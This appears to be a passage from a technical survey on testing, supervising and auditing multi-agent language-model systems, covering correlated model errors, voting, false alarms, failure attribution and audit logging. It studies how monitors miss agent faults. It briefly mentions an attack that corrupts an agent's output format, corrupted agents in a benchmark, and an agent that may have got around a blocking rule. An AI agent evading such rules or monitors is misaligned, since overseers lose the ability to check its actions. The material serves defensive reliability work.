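These tests are much easier to interpret if the system records every message, model reply and tool call. The program in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* saves paired traces of a normal run and a run with an injected fault, so that a tester can see where they diverge. It doesn't yet compare the traces automatically or rank possible causes, so people have to read them themselves.

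Traces can also reveal faults through their side effects. In a test of *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for teams of agents, researchers used an attack to make an agent's language model produce output in an invalid format. The agent could not read the output, and the run took longer and used far more tokens. An accidental formatting fault could have the same effect, and an operator who tracked running time and token use might notice it even if the final answer was correct.

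A trace records only what happened, so a reader can miss something an agent failed to do. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal task, the lead agent failed to ask for the expert's report. No message in the trace was wrong, and a reader could recognise the fault only by knowing that another agent had the report.

### Correct answers from poor coordination

Scoring an orchestrator's final answers is the easiest way to test it, but this can miss poor coordination. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve 20 short calculations, each of which combined the results of two smaller ones. The model planned the calculation in steps in one condition and solved everything at once in the other. Its final answers were all correct in both conditions, but it produced all three expected partial results when it planned and an average of only 37 percent of them when it did not.

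This is modest evidence, because solving an easy problem in one step is not a fault. It does show that an auditor can't determine from the final score whether an orchestrator divided a task properly. An orchestrator with a perfect score on small tasks might still do badly on a task that is too large for one step.

The flat workflow that Zhou and colleagues tested is stronger evidence, because its second path kept an intermediate agent's mistakes from showing in the final score. Similarly, Anthropic's evaluations missed its routing fault partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A capable module or a second path can compensate for a defective orchestrator until the task is harder or the second path also fails.

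An orchestrated system can also get a respectable score while failing to return correct answers that its models found. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which several models worked together on difficult science questions. At least one model had the right answer to 95.5 percent of the questions, but the orchestrated system answered only 87.4 percent correctly. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the system had no certain way to tell which model was right.

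To find such problems, testers have to score the steps as well as the answer. In the bicycle study, they could remove some accident records before the coder received them, then see whether the orchestrator passed on the gap and whether the checker rejected the report. If the checker accepted the report and the published trend happened to be correct, the run would count as a success for the system but a failure for the checker.

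## What is a supervisor worth if it makes the same mistakes as its modules?

When the checker in the bicycle study accepts a report based on incomplete records, it fails on the same occasion as the module whose work it checks. The chance of such an uncaught failure is

P(uncaught failure) = P(module fails) × P(supervisor misses the failure | module has failed).

The second factor is the supervisor's conditional miss probability, which is the chance that it misses a failure when the module has failed. Suppose a module fails once in 100 cases, and its supervisor missed 5 percent of the faults that engineers planted to test it. If the supervisor also misses 5 percent of the module's real failures, one case in 2,000 ends in an uncaught failure (0.01 × 0.05). If it misses half of the real failures, one case in 200 does. The supervisor's test report is the same either way, but in the second case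 the supervisor only halves the number of uncaught failures instead of cutting it to a twentieth.

The difference can be this large because real failures happen on inputs that the module handles badly, so they are not a random sample of faults. The supervisor may handle the same inputs badly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two components fail on the same occasion for the same reason, as happened when the delivery robot crashed into the glass door. Its planner and supervisor both relied on the camera, so the supervisor would miss every failure of this kind, even if it reliably stopped for wooden doors.

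An auditor can estimate the conditional miss probability from real failures. If the supervisor catches all of 60 real failures, the probability is below about 5 percent (3/60) with 95 percent confidence. If a module fails once in 100 cases, collecting 60 failures takes about 6,000 cases, and someone has to know the right answer in each case to recognise the failures. Planted faults take much less work to collect, but they may be easier to spot than real ones.

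### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

An obvious remedy is to have different people build the two components. N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, extends this idea to several teams, who separately write a program from the same specification. A voter then takes the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two or more fail together in about 3 cases per million. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the cost of writing several versions was long a major obstacle. Now that language models can write programs cheaply, people have started to experiment with many versions again.

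In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that examines radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

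Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed in 1 percent of cases, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would produce such a case in only about one experiment in 5,000. Ganssle, a writer on embedded systems, quotes the experiment's conclusion that independence can be rejected at the 99 percent confidence level.

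The experiment used one problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong. Most of these results were intermediate, so programs that failed together didn't necessarily make the same wrong launch decision. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

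Despite the experiment's result, extra versions can bring considerable benefit on average, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They add that the diverse software in Airbus flight control systems had flown for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure. But engineers can't calculate the benefit for a particular system by multiplying failure rates.

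### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical model of this effect in 1985. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*, which is a measure of how difficult that input is. On any one input, two teams' programs fail independently. Over all inputs, each program fails with probability *p*, the average of *θ*, but the chance that both fail is the average of *θ*²:

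E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*).

The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the probability that two programs fail together is greater than *p*². If the first program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the second is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two components, A and B, that engineers build in different ways, so that each has its own difficult inputs. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives their formula for the chance that both fail:

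*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>).

Difficult inputs can explain the two figures for the module and its supervisor. Suppose 10 percent of inputs are difficult. The module fails on a tenth of these and on no others, so it fails on 1 percent of all inputs. The supervisor misjudges half of the difficult inputs and no others, so it errs on 5 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught failure in 2,000 inputs. But every failure happens on a difficult input, where the supervisor misses half, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 200. The covariance between the module's failures and the supervisor's errors, 0.0045, accounts for nine-tenths of that rate.

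The covariance can also be negative. If the supervisor erred only on inputs where the module never failed, it would catch every failure, even though its error rate was still 5 percent. A camera may miss a glass door that sonar detects, and sonar may miss a thick curtain that the camera detects. An auditor should therefore check which inputs each component handles badly, because components built by different teams may still fail on the same ones.

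Engineers could run both components and count how often they fail together, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. For example, to show that two components fail together less than once in a billion cases, engineers would need about three billion cases without a joint failure.

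### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a kind of system for which multiplication is sound. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station in which either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail in no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

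They call a component perfect if it will never fail critically, however long it is in use. They then describe the secondary system by the probability *p*<sub>B</sub> that it is not perfect, instead of by a failure rate. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is the primary system's failure rate, the argument is as follows:

1. If the secondary system is perfect, the reactor shuts down whatever the primary system does.
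2. If the secondary system is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the primary system fails.
3. The whole system can therefore fail only if the primary system fails on this demand and the secondary system is imperfect.
4. The secondary system either has a fault or does not, and this is the same for every demand. If the primary system fails, the demand is probably difficult, but that has no bearing on whether the secondary system contains a fault. The chance of both is therefore *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

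If both numbers are one in 1,000, the whole system fails on at most one in a million demands. Multiplying two failure rates this way would be wrong, because a difficult demand makes both failures more likely.

The argument treats both numbers as known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them, and a single misunderstanding could spoil both estimates. If the engineers had misunderstood what the reactor needs, for example, both systems might do the wrong thing. Rushby puts all such possibilities into one number *C*, the probability of a fault that makes both systems fail. The chance of failure is then about

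*C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's average estimates. With *C* at one in 100,000 and the other two at one in 1,000, the total is 1.1 in 100,000. Ten-elevenths of this comes from *C*, so a more thorough proof of the secondary system would hardly reduce it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, continue this work, because an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers can still depend on each other.

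To justify a claim that a monitor has only one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that assessors are confident captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Rushby would reserve most of the one in 1,000 for mistakes in translating the requirements into formal statements, so the chance that the program checking the proof is unsound would have to be about one in 10,000. He considers this a modest demand, but the core of one such program, HOL Light, has only about 400 lines and still turned out to contain two soundness bugs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes another source of evidence, the operating record of similar earlier systems.

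The delivery robot's supervisor is a good candidate for this argument because a computer can run all 1,600 of its cases. Other Simplex supervisors may be too, if they are simple enough. But the shared camera reading belongs in *C*. Littlewood and Rushby warn that processing sensor data can be a single point of failure even when everything after it is diverse.

The bound based on a supervisor's probability of imperfection doesn't help when the supervisor is a language model that checks reports. Engineers already know that the model makes mistakes, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound equals the module's own failure rate. They have to measure the conditional miss probability instead, which is the probability that the supervisor fails to catch an error, given that the module has made one.

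An arbiter can also waste the redundancy it manages. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The crew found some fuel tanks critically low and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the "healthiest" was supposed to send its results to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the comparison picked the one that could not send anything. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed.

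### Do different language models make different mistakes?

The designer of the bicycle study might try to make the checker more independent by using a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the average was 60 percent, compared with a third for random choices among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

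Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

These percentages are not conditional miss probabilities, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the module's answer if the two match. Its chance of missing a wrong answer is

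P(checker is wrong | module is wrong) × P(same answer | both are wrong).

If the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the module gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the module on 60 percent of those, it misses 30 percent of the module's mistakes. Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model to mark the others. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was especially large for models from the marker's own company. Each marker also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

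Measuring models' shared errors against random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers would coincide by chance. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible.

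The study compared pairs of models to find which share the fewest mistakes. For each pair, a program compressed the two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Answers written in similar patterns compress well together. The study then subtracted the similarity that came merely from using the same characters equally often. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared mistakes on the benchmarks, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Differences in meaning had almost no effect (0.141 and 0.139), so a designer can't assume that two models fail independently because they express different ideas. Even the pairs with the most different writing patterns shared more mistakes than chance would predict. The link between writing patterns and shared mistakes is also fairly weak. It pointed in the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four.

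Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models were older, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

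Agents that communicate can lose even more independence. Reid and colleagues list "conformity bias" as a danger separate from using similar models, because agents that read each other's answers may reinforce an error instead of evaluating it. A checker that sees the coder's explanation before forming its own judgement might be easier to mislead than one that sees only the data.

### Can a vote make agents reliable?

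If two models are too similar, a designer might use many models and take the most common answer. But Chen (2026) explains in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if *β* is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no router, vote or other method that selects one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − *β*.

Comparing models in pairs is not enough to determine *β*. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong:

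| | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| Second group | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

In both groups, every pair of models shares exactly one wrong question. But the whole first group is wrong on question 1, so even a perfect selector could get at most three questions right. In the second group, at least one model is right on every question, so a perfect selector would get all four. A majority vote can fall well short of that limit. If the wrong answers matched, it would do worse with the second group than with the first, getting only question 4 right, because two of the three models are wrong on each of the others.

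Chen measured *β*, the share of tasks on which every model fails, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured rate. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 percent. The models all failed together on 7.9 percent of programming tasks and on 12.7 percent of science questions that came without a list of options. With a list, one of the 67 models may guess correctly, which hides the shared failure.

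Chen also found that the best of 15 models scored 92.3 percent on a mixture of tasks, while perfect selection among them would have scored 96.7 percent. Actual routers achieved almost none of this gain. One router, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, chose the same model for every question. When the models were equally good, however, a varied group did beat repeated answers from one model.

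Patel and colleagues make a far stronger claim for voting. In their system, several agents carry out each small step of a task, and a program takes the answer from the largest group of similar results. They report that this reduces a 5 percent error rate to 3.4 errors per million steps. The system starts with five agents and adds up to eight more when the vote is close. If 13 agents each err independently 5 percent of the time, the chance that seven or more are wrong is indeed about one in a million.

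But Patel and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families, and they give a formula for this situation. With probability *ρ*, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. If *p* is each agent's error rate and *P*<sub>ind</sub> is the error rate of an independent vote, the system's error rate is

(1 − *ρ*) × *P*<sub>ind</sub> + *ρp*.

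With *ρ* at 0.08 and *p* at 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the claimed rate. The paper states that a vote among 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But by its formula, even a vote among 13 agents has an error rate below 3.4 per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

Adding agents only when the vote is close also fails when four or all five of the first agents give the same wrong answer, because the vote looks decisive and the system adds no more agents. Even with independent errors, four or more of the five would be wrong about 30 times per million, which is already nine times the claimed rate if their wrong answers match.

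Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error all the agents share. Their steps are small and have definite answers, so shared errors may be rarer than on Chen's mathematics problems. But to confirm an error rate of 3.4 per million, they would need to test almost 900,000 steps with known answers and find no mistakes.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven agents gave the right answer even when six were faulty. Their method gives more weight to confident agents and measures confidence from activity inside the language model. They tested it on ten mathematics questions and ten safety questions, chosen because strong models answered them well and weak models did not. Ten right answers out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent. When the method used the agents' own statements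 of confidence instead, the groups got only 20 to 40 percent of the safety questions right. Weighting by confidence also does not protect against a mistake that the best agent makes confidently.

### What false alarms cost

A supervisor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose 1 percent of cases contain a fault, and a supervisor detects 95 percent of the faults but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the sound cases. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound. The supervisor raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16 percent of its alarms are real. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 99 times as many sound cases as faulty ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1 percent.

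If every alarm stops the system, about five stops in six are unnecessary. The problem is worse for a supervisor that checks continuously. If an outdoor robot's supervisor checks the gap to an obstacle every 0.2 seconds, it makes 18,000 checks an hour. A false alarm in one check out of 10,000 would stop the robot almost twice an hour. Its operators might raise the alarm threshold or turn the supervisor off. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had delayed emergency braking by a second in the car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

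A second supervisor can reduce either missed faults or false alarms, depending on how the designers combine it with the first. The table assumes that both supervisors have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 5% | 495 | 16% |
| Two, and either can stop the system | 0.25% | 965 | 9% |
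| Two, and both must agree to stop it | 9.75% | 25 | 78% |

If the second supervisor always makes the same mistakes as the first, both arrangements give the figures in the top row. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a possibly perfect monitor concerns missed faults. Rushby shows that when either system can cause a shutdown, the second cannot prevent the first's needless shutdowns and can add its own.

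Whether a supervisor is worth having depends on how bad a failure is compared with a stop. The supervisor in the example makes 590 stops to prevent 95 failures, so it is worth having if a failure is more than about six times as bad as a stop. If it misses half of the real failures, it makes 545 stops to prevent 50, and a failure has to be about 11 times as bad. A collision with a person easily meets either condition, but a slightly wrong figure in a bicycle report may not if the alternative is to return no report at all.

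Designers can also make the response to an alarm less disruptive. Rushby considers it acceptable for a fuel monitor to warn the pilot, but not for a monitor that detects an unusual rolling motion to restart the electronics behind the cockpit displays. In the delivery robot, a first alarm could reduce the speed and trigger a sonar reading, and the robot would stop only if the sonar also detected an obstacle. This would avoid most stops caused by the camera's false alarms, but the robot would hit a thick curtain that the camera had detected and the sonar had missed.

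## After a failure, can an auditor tell which component caused it?

If every supervisor misses a mistake and the system fails, its engineers have to decide which part to repair. For a team of language-model agents, the main evidence is the trace, or record, of the run. Failure attribution means using the trace of a failed run to identify the responsible component and the decisive step where it went wrong.

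### What counts as the decisive step?

The usual definition asks what would have happened if one step had been different. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state it formally. Keep everything before step *t*, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, and let the system continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step *t* is a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest one:

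*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting step *t* makes the run succeed }.

The replaced action has to be a mistake. Otherwise the first step would nearly always qualify, because the first agent could have prevented every later mistake by writing out the complete answer.

Suppose three agents (an orchestrator, a researcher and a coder) carry out the bicycle study, and the orchestrator must run a checking program before publishing a report. The published report wrongly claims that accidents fell last year.

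| Step | What happened | What would have saved the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher delivered records for 11 months instead of 12 | Delivering all 12 |
| 2 | The coder's program printed the number of months, and the coder ignored it | Asking for the missing month |
| 3 | The orchestrator published the report without running the check | Running the check, which would have sent the report back |

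All three steps are decisive errors, and the researcher is at fault under the earliest-step rule. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns fault to a later component if it was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under that rule, the orchestrator is at fault. The coder isn't at fault under either rule, although the easiest repair might be to make its program stop when a month is missing.

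The definition can also fail to identify a decisive step. Suppose the coder had also used the wrong population figure, and would do so again in any new run. Correcting only the researcher's mistake or only the population figure would leave the report wrong, so neither step is decisive.

Randomness also makes the cause harder to identify. If three in ten reruns from step 2 succeed without correction, a single success after correcting step 2 is weak evidence that it caused the failure. Engineers would have to rerun the system several times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

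*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible attributions, while most benchmarks assume a single root cause. Experts who independently labelled the failures collected by Chen and colleagues only partly agreed, with agreement of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is complete agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. A program scored against the final labels can therefore lose points for an answer that some of the experts had also given.

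### How accurate are automatic methods?

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs and the right step in 14.2 percent.

The figure for agents is less impressive than it looks, because the teams are small. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, used 121 of the runs, of which 23 had two agents, 89 had three and 9 had four. A random guess would name the right agent in about 36 percent of these runs.

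Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they received. By Chen and colleagues' estimate, this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of its runs. They therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems, with the complete input to every step and the software needed to run each system again. They compared five methods, all of which knew the correct answer to the task:

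| Method | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Read one step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Halve the trace repeatedly | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Search the trace with tools | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Search, then replay suspicious steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In the simplest method, a language model reads the whole trace and names the component and step most likely to have caused the failure. A model that reads one step at a time stops at the first step it flags as wrong, so a false alarm can end the search too early. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of correct steps, it has a 38 percent chance of reaching a mistake at step 20 (0.95<sup>19</sup>).

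Halving means asking which half of the trace contains the mistake, then dividing that half again. A trace of 32 steps needs five such decisions. If each is right 80 percent of the time, the search finds the mistake only 33 percent of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). Half a trace is also hard to judge alone, because a mistake may look reasonable until its consequences appear.

An agent with search tools can look up details in the trace as it needs them. The last method, replay, restarts the system from a step that the agent suspects and tests what happens under different conditions. Researchers in the captioning study did something similar by hand when they corrected one module's output and reran the rest of the program. In TraceElephant, replay found the right step in 73 of the 220 runs, compared with 67 for search alone. This small gain requires a system that engineers can restart from the middle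 of a run.

Complete records made a larger difference. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the searching agent's accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent at identifying the component and from 30 to 17 percent at identifying the step. Knowing the correct answer to the task also helped. Without it, even the method with replay found the right step in only 27.6 percent of runs. An auditor investigating a real failure may not know the correct answer.

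Other researchers train models specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer* produced its training examples by replaying failed runs with changes and by planting faults in successful ones. Its small model did up to 18.18 percent better on Who&When than large general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Giving its diagnoses to existing agent systems as feedback raised their performance by 4.8 to 14.2 percent, so an imperfect diagnosis can still help with repairs.

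ReCast, one of the newest methods, uses hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a trace. Jin and colleagues found that these numbers hardly distinguish the decisive step from the step before it or from the rest of the trace, so they trained a second network on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs to bring out the difference. ReCast had the highest step accuracy on four benchmarks, including the two parts of Who&When, where it beat the next-best method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points.

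### Asking the agents themselves

A single model that reads everything may not process a long trace reliably, and it may lack knowledge of the field. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead asked the agents that had done the work to identify the faulty components. In their protocol, POIROT, each agent privately reviews its own behaviour and that of the others, writes a report and votes for the components it considers faulty. A program then adds up the votes.

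Besides Who&When, they used two systems with planted faults. RehabTeam plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy, using synthetic patients. It has three agents (a doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist), but a fault can also lie with the robot or a parent. TradingAgents has twelve agents that analyse shares and decide on trades. In one planted fault, the news analyst invents a corporate scandal.

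The table gives the share of cases in which each method named exactly the right components, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the language model.

| Method | Who&When | RehabTeam | TradingAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 30.6% | 17.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents vote after separate self-assessment | 55.4% | 63.3% | 85.3% |
| Agents read all the reports, then vote | 57.9% | 58.0% | 36.3% |
| Agents also question each other, then vote | 57.9% | 42.0% | 66.7% |

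Separate self-assessment beat the single evaluator with all three language models on all three sets, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine comparisons. Sharing the reports made the agents agree more in every comparison but never significantly improved accuracy. On TradingAgents, it significantly lowered accuracy with every model.

The cause was a harmless oddity in the data feed for the fundamentals analyst, the agent that studies company accounts. The feed contained financial results from after the simulated date, and most of the agents mentioned this in their reports. When the agents voted separately, they named the problem they considered most serious, which was usually the planted fault. After reading that many other agents suspected the fundamentals analyst, they often kept their original suspect and added the analyst. The analyst then had at least as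 many votes as the component that was actually at fault. With two of the three models, sharing turned about half of all TradingAgents verdicts from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

Questioning each other made the agents less unanimous, but their votes were still less accurate than when they had voted separately. They had already read each other's reports, so their errors were correlated, which weakens any vote. The size of the drop on TradingAgents depended on that one conspicuous oddity, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues deliberately left in because real systems contain such oddities.

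The agents had an advantage over the single evaluator because POIROT's program used the true number of faults. It named that many components, choosing those with the most votes. The single evaluator had to decide how many components to list, and its answer counted as wrong if it had one too many or too few. After a real failure, nobody knows the number of faults in advance. The agents' advantage can't explain the harm from sharing, because all versions of the vote had it.

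Separate self-assessment also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single evaluator on the two systems with planted faults. With questioning, it used 78 to 111 times as many on TradingAgents.

### Raising the alarm during a run

By the time an auditor traces a failure to a component, the agents may already have sent an email or deleted a file. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor a run as it happens. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies a step and an agent. It has no access to later steps or the run's outcome.

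They trained the model on pairs of unfinished runs that differed by one step. The shorter run ended just before the decisive error, and the right response was to continue. The longer run ended with the error, and the right response was to raise an alarm. In a second stage, the model received a higher reward the closer it came to the right step, and more for naming the right agent.

On runs held back from training, the small model raised a false alarm in 2.4 percent of sound runs and found the exact step in 59.5 percent of faulty ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general model in the comparison, raised a false alarm in 43.2 percent of sound runs and found the exact step in 54.0 percent of faulty ones. If 100 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the small model would interrupt about 22 of the 900 sound runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 389.

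The false-alarm rate may be higher in practice because Zhang and colleagues removed every successful run that contained an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal. Agents often make small mistakes and recover from them, and an auditor might take such a mistake for a decisive error. Many of the faulty runs contained planted errors, which may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

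The results on Who&When are harder to interpret. The small model scored 57.69 percent for identifying the step, compared with 38.10 percent for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't refer to the same number of runs. They fit 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, so each model's score may include only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, the small model was right more often when it raised an alarm, but it found no more decisive errors than GPT-4.1.

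In one run, a search agent gave a town's name as Horwich instead of Bolton, and its manager passed the mistake on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never flagged an error, and Gemini 3 Flash attributed the failure to the manager's plan, one step before the mistake. The small model correctly identified the search agent but placed the mistake at step 5 instead of step 3.

### Where to place a limited number of checks

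Checking every step is expensive if each check requires a call to a large model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a way to choose which outputs to check when the number of checks is fixed. They give each output a weight

*w* = *g* × (1 + *d*),

where *g* is the number of rounds since anyone last checked the agent that produced it, and *d* is the number of later outputs that depend on it. The exposure of an output is the sum of its own weight and the weights of all the unchecked outputs that feed into it. The program picks the check that most reduces the total exposure, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up its checks.

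Suppose the bicycle study produces four outputs in a row (the records, the trends, a draft and the final report), and *g* is 1 for all of them. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without a check, the exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, for a total of 30. Checking the records lowers the total to 18, checking the trends lowers it to 16, and checking the draft lowers it to 21. A single check is therefore best placed on the trends, where it covers both the records and the calculation before the later steps use them. BRA-Audit always checks the final result in the last round, and that check counts towards the limit.

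The method was tested on AgentsNet, a set of coordination problems such as electing a leader, with some agents supplying corrupted information. (The paper calls these agents malicious, but the term includes accidental errors.)

| Protection | Average score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No corrupted agents, no protection | 0.816 | 26,700 |
| Corrupted agents, no protection | 0.441 | 39,500 |
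| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54,500 |
| PeerGuard, which checks every round | 0.836 | 65,800 |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.866 | 76,100 |

BRA-Audit restored the score to its original level with 17 percent fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28 percent fewer than debate, though both scored slightly higher. It still used twice as many tokens as an unprotected team without corrupted agents. The scores don't measure the false-alarm rate, because a false alarm makes the system discard sound work and redo it, which can increase token use without changing the score.

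Wang and colleagues save tokens by treating any output that passes a check as correct, so later checks examine only what came after it. If a check wrongly approves the trends, a later check of the draft won't re-examine the records. An auditor investigating a failure therefore should not assume that the fault came after the last successful check.

### What the record has to contain

All of these methods depend on what the system recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for an audit after the fact. The auditor must be able to recover each important action and its circumstances, check whether it followed the rules, trace who or what was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the record.

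Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log records both actions, but it omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a rule blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the rule. According to the researchers, existing tools often record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents poorly or not at all.

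| What to record | What an auditor can determine from it |
|---|---|
| Each message as sent and as received | Whether the sender made the mistake or the message changed on the way |
| The full input to each module | Whether the module made a mistake or followed bad instructions |
| Versions of models, instructions and tools | Which version failed, and how to replay the run faithfully |
| Retries and fallbacks | Which attempt, and which component, produced the result |
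| Approvals and blocked actions | Whether the system followed its rules, and who permitted an exception |
| Handovers between agents | Who asked for an action, as well as who carried it out |

If the log contains only the sender's copy of a message, damage in transit looks like a mistake by the receiver. In the experiments with damaged messages, an auditor with only the worker's copy would have seen complete evidence and might have blamed the verifier for rejecting it. A log that doesn't record which model answered can also mislead the auditor. If a router sent a question to a weaker model, a replay may use the stronger one and succeed, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the failure was bad luck.

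A log can have many entries and still lack a field the auditor needs. Suppose a rule requires a person's approval before the agent may use a certain tool. If the system never records approvals, the auditor can't determine whether the agent followed the rule. Missing entries can also be ambiguous. A log that shows no retries may mean that none occurred or that the system doesn't record them. Nian and colleagues suggest that auditors may need explicit markers for the beginning and end of each phase to distinguish these cases.

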